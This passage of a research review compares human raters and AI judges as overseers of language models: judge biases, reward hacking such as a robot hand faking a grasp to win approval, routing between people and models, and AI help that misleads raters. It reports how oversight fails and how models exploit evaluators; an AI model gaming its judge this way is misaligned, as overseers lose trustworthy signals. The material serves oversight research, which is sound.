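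Lang and Forré suggest crediting the approval to what the rater believed had happened. They describe behaviour as a list of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. If $r_j$ is how much the person values feature $j$, then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_j b_j r_j \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_j a_j r_j$$

where $b_j$ is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present and $a_j$ is how strongly it really is. Suppose the person values a grasp at 10 and nothing else. The misleading video gets a rating of 10, and ordinary training rewards the model for holding its hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the rater believed in the grasp ($b = 1$, $a = 0$) would conclude that grasping is worth 10 and that this attempt was worth nothing.

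The calculation doesn't always have a single solution. If raters who believe the hand has grasped the ball always believe it has lifted the ball too, their ratings reveal only the combined value of grasping and lifting. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs vary enough from case to case to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

The proposal is theoretical, and the hard part in practice would be finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to represent those beliefs, which could work for a familiar illusion like the robot hand. But if the model also failed to detect an illusion, it would classify the rater's false belief as correct, and the mistake would stay in the reward.

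### What do AI judges overrate?

AI judges have systematic biases too, some unrelated to what an answer says. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues found that a model's win rate with a GPT-4 judge could rise from 22.9 per cent when the model was told to be brief to 64.3 per cent when it was told to be detailed.

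A developer can largely cancel the effect of order by asking for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, and can adjust for length statistically. It is harder to tell whether a judge unfairly favours its own answers, because they may really be better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with questions that had checkable answers. Models that answered better were also generally better judges. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. The task also matters, since Guo and colleagues found no sign that Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers when it graded them against a human answer key.

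Recent model judges can still give too much weight to style. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend collected complaints that users had made during real conversations with AI models. They had a model revise each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the better revision in cases where only the one based on the complaint had fixed the problem. It picked that revision in 34 per cent of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and in 54 per cent when the smaller Qwen3-8B had.

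The judge could also declare a tie, so 50 per cent isn't the right baseline for random guessing. A bigger problem with the result is that an AI model decided which revisions had fixed the complaint. On the real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

A second experiment doesn't have this weakness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user, not just the inactive ones. Decisions about what had been fixed agreed well with human checks (kappa 0.81). When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original at least 96 per cent of the time. But when it compared two of Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose the corrected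 one just 54.6 per cent of the time. Revisions made without a complaint tended to change the style more, and these changes seem to have made the judge less sensitive to the error.

With Qwen3-8B's revisions, the judge was right 80.9 per cent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because a strong judge can easily see errors that are too hard for a much weaker model, while errors that are too hard for Gemini 3 Flash are also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash as the judge of Qwen3-8B's revisions. It was right in 87.7 per cent of the cases where it could fix the error without help, and 72.2 per cent of those where it had needed the complaint.

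The useful information came from users who had run into a problem with an answer they needed, so this doesn't show that hired raters would do better. Human annotators found it extremely difficult to compare the revisions because they were long and covered many specialised subjects.

### What happens when the models change?

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody trains against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The answers came in pairs, one correct and one incorrect, from the same model to the same question, so the reference label didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

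On difficult mathematics problems, the judges were between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. It usually did little harm to accuracy on older answers, with changes ranging from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.1-point gain. Nearly all the retrained judges were less accurate on older answers than on newer ones, so the newer answers can't simply have been harder to judge.

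New questions were an even bigger problem. Most of the judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, generally lost the most. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions may therefore overestimate how well it will do on the unfamiliar ones, where oversight matters most. Singh and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell from their results whether human raters would have done better.

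An AI judge can also be accurate enough to reject weak systems but not to choose among strong ones. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which AI systems made teaching videos for a specified kind of learner. An AI judge based on Gemini 3 Flash scored the entries from 77 teams and selected the top ten. Then 59 people compared videos from those ten in pairs.

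The judge filtered out weak and off-topic entries well, but its ranking of the ten best systems barely agreed with the crowd's (rank correlation −0.17). The crowd ranked the judge's top two eighth and tenth. A panel of teachers and academics chose the crowd's favourite, which the judge had ranked fourth, as the winner of the final.

The judge's average scores for the ten systems ranged only from about 4.5 to 4.7 out of 5. Its scores hardly changed when Lin and colleagues ran it again, so more runs wouldn't have produced a better ranking. Some disagreement was likely because the judge itself had chosen the ten, and any systems it overrated had a better chance of being chosen. Teams could also use its feedback during a warm-up round, but Lin and colleagues didn't test whether this led teams to make videos that suited the judge.

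Among the organisers' own test systems, the judge gave its lowest scores to one that looked up existing videos made by people, mainly because the videos didn't cover everything requested. Yet the crowd preferred these videos in 17 of 27 comparisons with three of the ten shortlisted systems. This doesn't prove that the videos taught better, since nobody measured what students learned. A clear, well-presented video may win votes even if it leaves out something the learner needs.

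### Which errors grow as models improve?

Human raters make more random errors than AI judges, because their attention varies and they disagree on close cases. Collecting more votes reduces these errors, and a reward model can average over them. An AI judge often gives the same verdict each time it sees a case, which can make it look more reliable than it is. The table compares the main systematic errors, which more votes don't remove.

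| Systematic error | Who makes it | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring agreement and flattery | People, and reward models trained on their choices | Training on approval |
| Accepting a convincing wrong answer | People, especially outside their expertise | Training on approval or on an imitation of it |
| Preferring length or polish to content | People and AI judges | Training that rewards style |
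| Missing errors the judge couldn't fix | AI judges, and probably people | A smaller gap in ability between judge and model |
| Misjudging unfamiliar kinds of answer | Trained AI judges | New models and new questions |

A larger model doesn't necessarily exploit its judge more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true score. The larger model gained less from the training because it started better. They warned that neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge, and that their formulas might fail for models that can.

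A model's ability more clearly affects which mistakes remain. Weak models make obvious errors that almost any judge can catch. As models improve, these errors disappear first, leaving the ones that people and AI judges find hardest to see. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results show this for AI judges. Wen and colleagues showed that training can have this effect for human judges, but they didn't compare models of different ability. We therefore don't know whether human or AI judges lose accuracy faster as the models they judge improve.

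Overall accuracy can hide a rater's failure to catch mistakes. Suppose a rater approves everything a model produces. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, so is the rater. If a better model is right 95 per cent of the time, the rater's accuracy rises to 95 per cent, although it still hasn't caught any mistakes. To find out whether a rater is providing oversight, a developer has to measure how often it rejects the current model's wrong answers.

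Singh and colleagues showed that retraining can help an AI judge keep up with new models, though each new version of the judge needs testing again. Evolved human priors don't change from one model to the next. This protects them from errors in the latest training data, but it also means that training can keep optimizing against the same priors. The raters who watched the robot hand had good intuitions about objects, but the model learned to get their approval in a case where those intuitions were wrong.

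## Can human and model judgments correct each other?

A developer can use both human and model judges. If people and models make different mistakes, each could correct some of the other's. Researchers call the result complementarity when the combined judgments are more accurate than those of the better judge alone, whether that is the person or the model. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which the combination did worse on average than the better judge alone, and beat it in only 30 per cent of cases.

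### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Shi and colleagues define two quantities that show how much combining human and AI judgments could gain. The opportunity is the share of questions that people get right and the AI judge gets wrong, and the risk is the share where the reverse is true. Routing means deciding for each question whether to use the human's or the AI judge's answer. A perfect router would pick a right answer whenever either had one, so its accuracy would be the AI judge's accuracy plus the opportunity.

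They measured these quantities on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks resembled real oversight work, such as checking facts, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and judging whether an AI system had deceived someone. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares these answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

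| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent. A real router also sends people some questions that the AI judge had right. If it sends them a fraction $s$ of the opportunity and a fraction $t$ of the risk, its score is

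$$65.3 + 12.7\,s - 15.5\,t$$

The model alone scores 65.3 per cent. If a router sends people half of the cases where they would correct the model and a quarter of the cases where they would introduce an error, the score rises to 67.8 per cent. If it sends them half of both kinds, the score falls to 63.9 per cent.

If people and Sonnet had made their mistakes independently, people would have been right on 62.5 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been much larger, at 21.7 per cent. People were actually right on only 36.7 per cent of those questions, because they tended to get the same questions wrong as Sonnet.

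For two judges with the same accuracy $a$, the most that routing can add is

$$a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means that one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. With both judges at 65 per cent accuracy, the formula gives a possible gain of about 13 points for a person and a model, and 9 points for two models.

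The results fit this. On held-out questions, a perfect router between people and either model would have scored 78 or 79 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the two models together. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. So a developer who already has a good AI judge may gain more by adding a human than by adding a second, more accurate model.

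The size of the opportunity depends on how the researchers chose their questions. They kept a dataset only if a model scored below 70 per cent on a trial sample, since combining judges can't add much when one is nearly perfect. They rejected a test of spotting hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8 per cent, which would have limited the opportunity to 4.2 per cent. The 12.7 per cent figure therefore applies to tasks on which models often fail, and is weak evidence of how often people could correct a model in everyday oversight.

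### A case where routing worked

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that routing improved results on a fact-checking task. The researchers asked people and an AI judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained to search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and used the share of the remaining answers that agreed as its confidence.

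The AI judge was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6 per cent. The researchers then used the human vote only where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The table, whose middle row can be derived from the other two, shows why this helped.

| AI judge's confidence | Sentences | AI judge | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
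| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People also found the 280 uncertain sentences harder than the rest, but the AI judge's accuracy fell much further. Using the human vote for those sentences gave a net gain of about 30 right answers (280 × (0.713 − 0.605)), which raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold on the same sentences they used to report their results, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. But many other thresholds also beat the AI judge alone, and the same threshold gave 90.3 per cent with a later set of human ratings. Three trained human fact-checkers provided the reference labels for each sentence, so any misconception they shared with the raters would have counted as correct.

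### Why five raters were not much better than one

The same study shows how much human raters' mistakes overlap. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and each sentence had between five and six ratings on average. If five raters with that accuracy made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.751^{k}\, 0.249^{\,5-k} \approx 0.90$$

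The actual majority was right only 80.6 per cent of the time. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7 per cent for what appears to be the same vote, which is still well short of 90.)

Raters may find the same sentences difficult, which could explain the gap. Suppose half the sentences are obvious and the other half are so obscure that everyone guesses. Each rater averages 75 per cent, and so does the majority vote, because on the obscure sentences it is right only half the time, just as each rater is.

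Shared error could explain it too. Suppose raters are right 90 per cent of the time on three quarters of the sentences, but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. They again average 75 per cent. A majority of five would be right on about 78 per cent of the sentences overall, but on only 16 per cent of the misleading ones.

The published averages don't show how much each explanation contributed, but under either one, a judge that makes different mistakes is more useful than a sixth rater like the first five.

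### Why routing often gains nothing

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing by confidence on a wider range of questions, with GPT-5-mini as the AI judge. The opportunity was only 8.9 per cent, and the best router for unaided human answers raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, or four more right answers on 952 test questions. The deception row in the table pools three tests.

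| Kind of question | Number | People | AI judge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Understanding long texts | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Very hard expert questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Deception | 184 | 65.8% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
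| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Three of the four extra answers came from the fact-finding questions, which were most like Jain and colleagues' task. The raters were members of the public, so experts might have added much more on the science questions. The study was also too small to establish such a slight gain. Xu and colleagues estimate it had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

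The deception result is the most disappointing for oversight, because people and the model seemed to detect different things. People more often detected manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model more often detected technical threats and sabotage within routine work. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the router could not use the model's confidence to identify which cases needed a person.

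Shi and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting the confidence scores, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which should have inflated the results. The average was still 0.3 points below the better single judge. Some rules did help. For example, choosing the judge whose answers agreed more with each other raised Sonnet's overall test score from 67.0 to 67.9 per cent. A perfect router would have added about 12 points.

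Confidence somewhat predicted which answers were right in their study. Sonnet stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64 per cent. This wasn't enough to separate the chance to correct a model from the slightly larger risk of overruling it when it was right. One router learned to use Gemini's answer every time, and so missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected it.

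The most serious errors for a router are the ones a model makes consistently. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the wrong answer five times out of five. The router measures confidence by this consistency, so it kept Sonnet's wrong answers.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by their content. They gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules about the kinds of question that suit people, based on patterns in Xu and colleagues' data, and had it choose between its own answers and people's. The chosen answers scored about one point below the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns from one set of tasks didn't carry over well to the next, which suggests that routing may also work poorly on cases that are new to everyone.

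### When is combining hopeless?

Guo, Wu and Yiu prove a limit for any rule that combines two judges using only their answers and their confidence. For yes-or-no questions, such a rule can beat the better judge if and only if

$$\rho_{HM} < \rho^{*}$$

where $\rho_{HM}$ is the correlation between the human's and the model's errors and $\rho^{*}$ is a threshold that depends on how good the judges are. When both judges have the same accuracy and are barely better than guessing, the threshold is roughly equal to that accuracy, or about 0.5.

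A rule that picks the more confident judge matters only when the two judges disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is then right, and the rule improves accuracy only if confidence identifies that judge more reliably than always trusting whichever judge is more accurate overall. As the judges' errors become more correlated, they disagree less often, and a larger share of their disagreements come from cases where both are unsure. Above the threshold correlation, confidence no longer identifies the right judge often enough for the rule to help.

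Guo, Wu and Yiu tested this on people and programs labelling photographs. In pairs below the threshold, the combination beat the better judge by 4.2 points on average. In pairs above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

The theorem assumes that each judge's confidence follows a particular statistical model, and it doesn't cover discussions in which people and models produce new answers together. The simple threshold also shouldn't be applied to accurate judges. The paper states that two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time need an error correlation below 0.8, but its own formula, which reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$ for judges of equal accuracy $a$, gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. For judges about as accurate as the people and Sonnet in Shi and colleagues' study, the threshold is about 1, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem therefore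 doesn't explain why their routers failed, since a good rule may exist even if no one has found a signal that makes it work.

A developer also has to know how good an AI judge is, and often doesn't when a model or a task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's estimate without knowing exactly how accurate it is. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, the person needs to know only that the AI's estimates follow the truth to at least some minimum degree. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is certain only when

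$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human estimate} \mid \text{truth})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human estimate})}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the two judges' errors, and $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in human estimates that is noise. If this share is half, $\gamma$ has to be less than half of $\delta$. The fraction gets smaller as the person's judgment improves, which makes the condition harder to meet.

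Byun and Wilder then compared human and model errors on forecasting questions and predictions of social science results. The errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. A developer therefore can't assume that the errors of a new AI judge and a human rater will offset each other, and needs to test both on some cases with known answers.

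### Why AI help can reduce human corrections

Routing keeps human and AI judgments separate until the end. A developer can instead show raters the AI's work to help them reach a verdict. Shi and colleagues tried this in two ways. Some raters saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Others saw Gemini's breakdown of the question into smaller ones, many of which it had already answered.

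Overall human accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5 per cent without help, 61.7 with the candidate answers and 64.5 with the breakdown. But raters did better on questions the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. On Sonnet's errors, human accuracy was 36.7 per cent without help and 20.6 per cent with the candidate answers. Since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the questions, the share of all questions that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent, and a perfect router's score fell from 78.0 to 72.4. The breakdown similarly lowered human accuracy on Gemini's errors from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

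Shi and colleagues collected these ratings in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters to the studies at random, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the change.

Individual cases show how the help could mislead raters. In one, raters chose between two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The user had preferred the reply that addressed this worry directly, and all three unaided raters chose it. For the other raters, Gemini broke the comparison into smaller questions. One was which reply offered more detailed and empathetic validation, and Gemini had already filled in the other reply as the answer. All three raters who saw this breakdown chose that other reply. Answering the small questions may have felt like careful reasoning, but these raters were mostly approving Gemini's preference.

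*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation, which is that people often treat an AI's opinion as new evidence when it rests on information they already have. Suppose a rater thinks a sentence is equally likely to be true or false, then reads an article that makes it four times as likely to be true as false (the numbers are invented). The rater should now be 80 per cent confident. An AI judge that has read the same article also reports 80 per cent. If the rater counts this as independent support, the odds go from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, and the rater's confidence rises to 94 per cent. The AI's report added no new information, so if the article is wrong, the rater has become more confident in a mistake.

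In this theory, the effect of AI help depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, even people who double-count the shared information judge better with help. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their judgments worse and a strong one improves them. With a great deal of overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the two together. Amin and colleagues didn't test raters of AI systems. Shi and colleagues' raters may have followed the model for a simpler reason, such as saving effort.

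### Showing evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using a different group of raters for each. On the 280 sentences the AI judge was unsure about, unaided raters were right 67.3 per cent of the time. The only group that clearly did better saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, and was right 73.3 per cent of the time.

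This evidence raised human accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 without it, which shows no sign of harm but is too small a difference to count as a gain. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86 per cent accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts.

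An AI judge can find a useful article and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the article has to interpret it themselves, and may do so correctly. Seeing the article might also prevent some double-counting, because the rater can tell when the AI is relying on one they have already read, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did not help them and did no clear harm. This was a weak test of debate as an oversight method, because the model had no training in arguing both sides and raters had a lot of text to read.

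Having raters with evidence judge the uncertain sentences raised the overall score from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because to get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues had reopened the task to people who had done it before.

A later round of the study makes this more likely. By then, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and showing raters evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Help that works for beginners can therefore make experienced raters less accurate, so a developer has to keep testing it on the current raters.

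AI help doesn't always lead people to correct fewer of the model's errors. When Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

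In that experiment, breaking questions into parts led to wrong final answers on all of the few deception cases. The model split the subject of the conversation into smaller questions, for instance about gardening, and none of them addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Help like this can keep people from correcting an error by directing their attention away from it.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own judgment before showing them any advice. They haven't tested this for oversight, but it would at least record what raters thought before the model could influence them. A router could then use that first answer even if the rater later changed it.

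### What were people noticing?

None of these studies isolates evolved priors as the cause of human corrections. Their breakdowns of human and AI errors suggest several other causes, some unrelated to priors.

People had their clearest measured success in fact-checking, where Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web. Knowing which website to trust is a learned skill. In Shi and colleagues' study, only the instructions for the household-robot task are known to have forbidden outside help, and nobody recorded what raters used, so some answers counted as human may have come from a search engine or another AI model.

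People can also correct a model because of a question's format. One of the datasets asked about cultural customs and offered four possible answers to each question, and a judge had to mark each answer true or false. Several could be true, but in 93 per cent of questions exactly one was. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one true and people disagreed, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. People may have known more about the customs, or they may just have expected each question to have one right answer. A developer could get much of the same benefit by telling Sonnet that usually only one answer is true.

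Deception looks like a better candidate for an evolved advantage, because people were right and the model was wrong on a relatively large share of those questions. Yet in one group of deception cases, people's advantage came entirely from accusing the AI system less often. They cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet flagged as deceptive, and wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet cleared. Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. Bond and DePaulo's judges also did better with true statements than with lies. People who tend to believe what they read would correct an overly suspicious model even if they had no special ability to detect lies.

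The household tasks are somewhat better evidence that people recognised something the models missed. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused two that people would have allowed. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted, so part of the difference was that people were more cautious in general. Caution explains the comparison with Gemini less easily, because people were right in 20 of 28 disagreements about unsafe tasks and still did about as well as Gemini on safe ones, where they were right in 13 of 27.

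Adults have spent years around stoves, knives and electrical sockets, and much of what they know about them comes from parents and accidents. To separate this learned knowledge from an evolved prior, researchers could test raters on unfamiliar dangers that depend on basic facts about solid objects, such as a new machine with a heavy part that could fall on someone. They could compare these with equally unfamiliar dangers that don't depend on such facts, such as an odourless gas, and recruit raters from places with very different homes and tools. If evolved expectations were responsible, raters from all these places should correct the model's mistakes about the falling part, and their advantage over the model should shrink or disappear for the gas.

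## When should human approval outrank an AI judge?

When a person and an AI judge give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. This makes it easy to derive a rule for whom to follow. Among items of one kind, let $a$ be the share that both get right, $h$ the share that only the person gets right, and $m$ the share that only the AI judge gets right. A developer who always follows the person is right on $a+h$ of the items, and one who always follows the AI judge is right on $a+m$. The person should therefore prevail if

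$$a + h > a + m, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad h > m$$

So a developer should follow the person if people are right more often than the AI judge on items of that kind.

The answer depends largely on how the developer divides items into kinds. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI judge was more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on sentences where it reported low confidence. The rule therefore favours people for those sentences and the AI judge for the rest. The developer must also be able to recognise a kind before knowing the answer, so "low-confidence sentences" qualifies but "sentences the AI judge got wrong" doesn't.

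"The person" is just as vague. It could mean a crowd worker with three minutes or a surgeon with a free afternoon, and the rule may favour only one of them.

To find out whether the human or the AI judge is right more often, a developer needs reference labels only for items on which they disagree, because when they agree they are both right or both wrong. But it still needs quite a few labels. If the human is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 69 per cent. Dividing items into narrower kinds makes the rule for whose judgment prevails more precise, but leaves fewer disagreements of each kind to check.

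### When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and the developer has to block or allow it. Allowing a harmful action costs ten times as much as blocking a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, given both verdicts, then blocking it costs $1-p$ on average and allowing it costs $10p$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

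The table applies this to 500 disagreements whose outcomes the developer established afterwards (the numbers are invented).

| Disagreement | Number | Harmful | Cost of blocking all | Cost of allowing all | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person says harmful, AI judge says safe | 200 | 30 | 170 | 300 | Block |
| AI judge says harmful, person says safe | 300 | 15 | 285 | 150 | Allow |

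In the first row, the person's warnings are right only 15 per cent of the time, but the developer should still follow them because that is above the threshold. In the second row, the AI judge's warnings are right 5 per cent of the time, too rarely to act on. Following the person throughout leads to a loss of 320, compared with 585 for following the AI judge. A developer who ignored the difference in losses would allow everything, since most actions in both rows are safe, and would lose 450.

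The calculation doesn't favour people as such. If the person had flagged 600 actions to catch the same 30 harmful ones, only 5 per cent of the person's flags would be right, and the developer should overrule those flags.

### Why does training need a stricter test?

Suppose judge A picks the worse of two answers in 10 per cent of comparisons, at random. Judge B does so in only 4 per cent, but always by preferring an answer with an invented source to one that admits the model doesn't know. B makes fewer mistakes, so it will often be the better choice for comparing two finished models.

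A still chooses the honest admission nine times in ten, so the reward model learns to score it higher. B chooses the invented source every time, and a model trained on B's choices will learn to invent a source whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it doesn't know the answer to 15 per cent of users' questions, about 15 per cent of its answers may contain an invention, even though B was right in 96 per cent of the training comparisons.

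A judge used for training therefore has to prefer the better answer in most comparisons for every kind of answer that training could make more common. Nobody can list all those kinds in advance. A practical test is to train the model for a while, then check the judge's verdicts on the trained model's answers against reference labels that weren't used in training. The test has to come after some training because the judge's accuracy can change as the answers change. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators rejected most wrong answers from the original model but approved most of those from the trained one.

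Evaluation can also become a mild form of training. If a developer makes 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, the judge's systematic errors influence which version is chosen, so the stricter test should apply there too.

### How many human labels can an AI judge save?

Reference labels are expensive, so developers would like AI judges to replace most of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They consider a developer who wants to estimate what share of a model's answers are good, using reference labels for a small random sample and an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts on as many answers as the developer likes. If the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, even the best unbiased method of combining the labels and verdicts needs at least half as many reference labels as the developer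 would need without the judge.

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. At best, each label does the work of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed 2.

An invented example shows why the correlation is low. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge wrongly rejects 108 of the correct answers and wrongly accepts 40 of the 100 incorrect ones, so its verdict is right 85 per cent of the time. But 108 of the 168 answers it rejects are correct, so a rejection is more likely to be the judge's mistake than the model's, and $\rho^2$ is only 0.15. Adding the judge's verdicts to 1,000 labels therefore gives about the same precision as 1,170 labels alone. Even if the judge rejected all 100 incorrect answers, along with 100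 correct ones, the equivalent would rise only to 1,800.

High agreement with the truth is therefore not enough, and a judge that has it can still rank models incorrectly. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models X and Y get the same 80 right, but X gets five more right and Y gets 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, X scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while Y, the more accurate model, scores 85 because it shares only five. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right.

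They also tested the limit on real benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It never exceeded two on a test in which experts compared chatbots' answers. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little.

The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. If a judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 10. The limit also assumes that the developer picks the labelled answers at random, and cleverer sampling might do somewhat better.

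The same mathematical limit applies to hired raters. If the majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the model, it is no better than a weak AI judge's verdict and can't serve as a reference label. The limit means good labels are still needed, whether people or machines supply them. People can supply them when they have the expertise, time or records to establish the answer, or when the question is what those people want.

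### How can a few human labels correct many AI ratings?

The standard method is prediction-powered inference. A developer measures the AI judge's average error on a small sample that people have also labelled, then subtracts that error from the judge's average on a much larger set. If $\hat y$ is the AI judge's rating and $y$ the human label,

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{average of } \hat y \text{ on the large set} \;-\; \text{average of } (\hat y - y) \text{ on the small set}$$

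Suppose an AI judge approves 71 per cent of 10,000 replies. People label another 500 replies, picked at random from the same source, and approve 305. The AI judge approves 360 of these 500. It approves 70 that people reject and rejects 15 that people approve, so it approves 55 too many, or 11 per cent of the 500. The corrected approval rate is therefore 71 − 11 = 60 per cent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. Here it works out as

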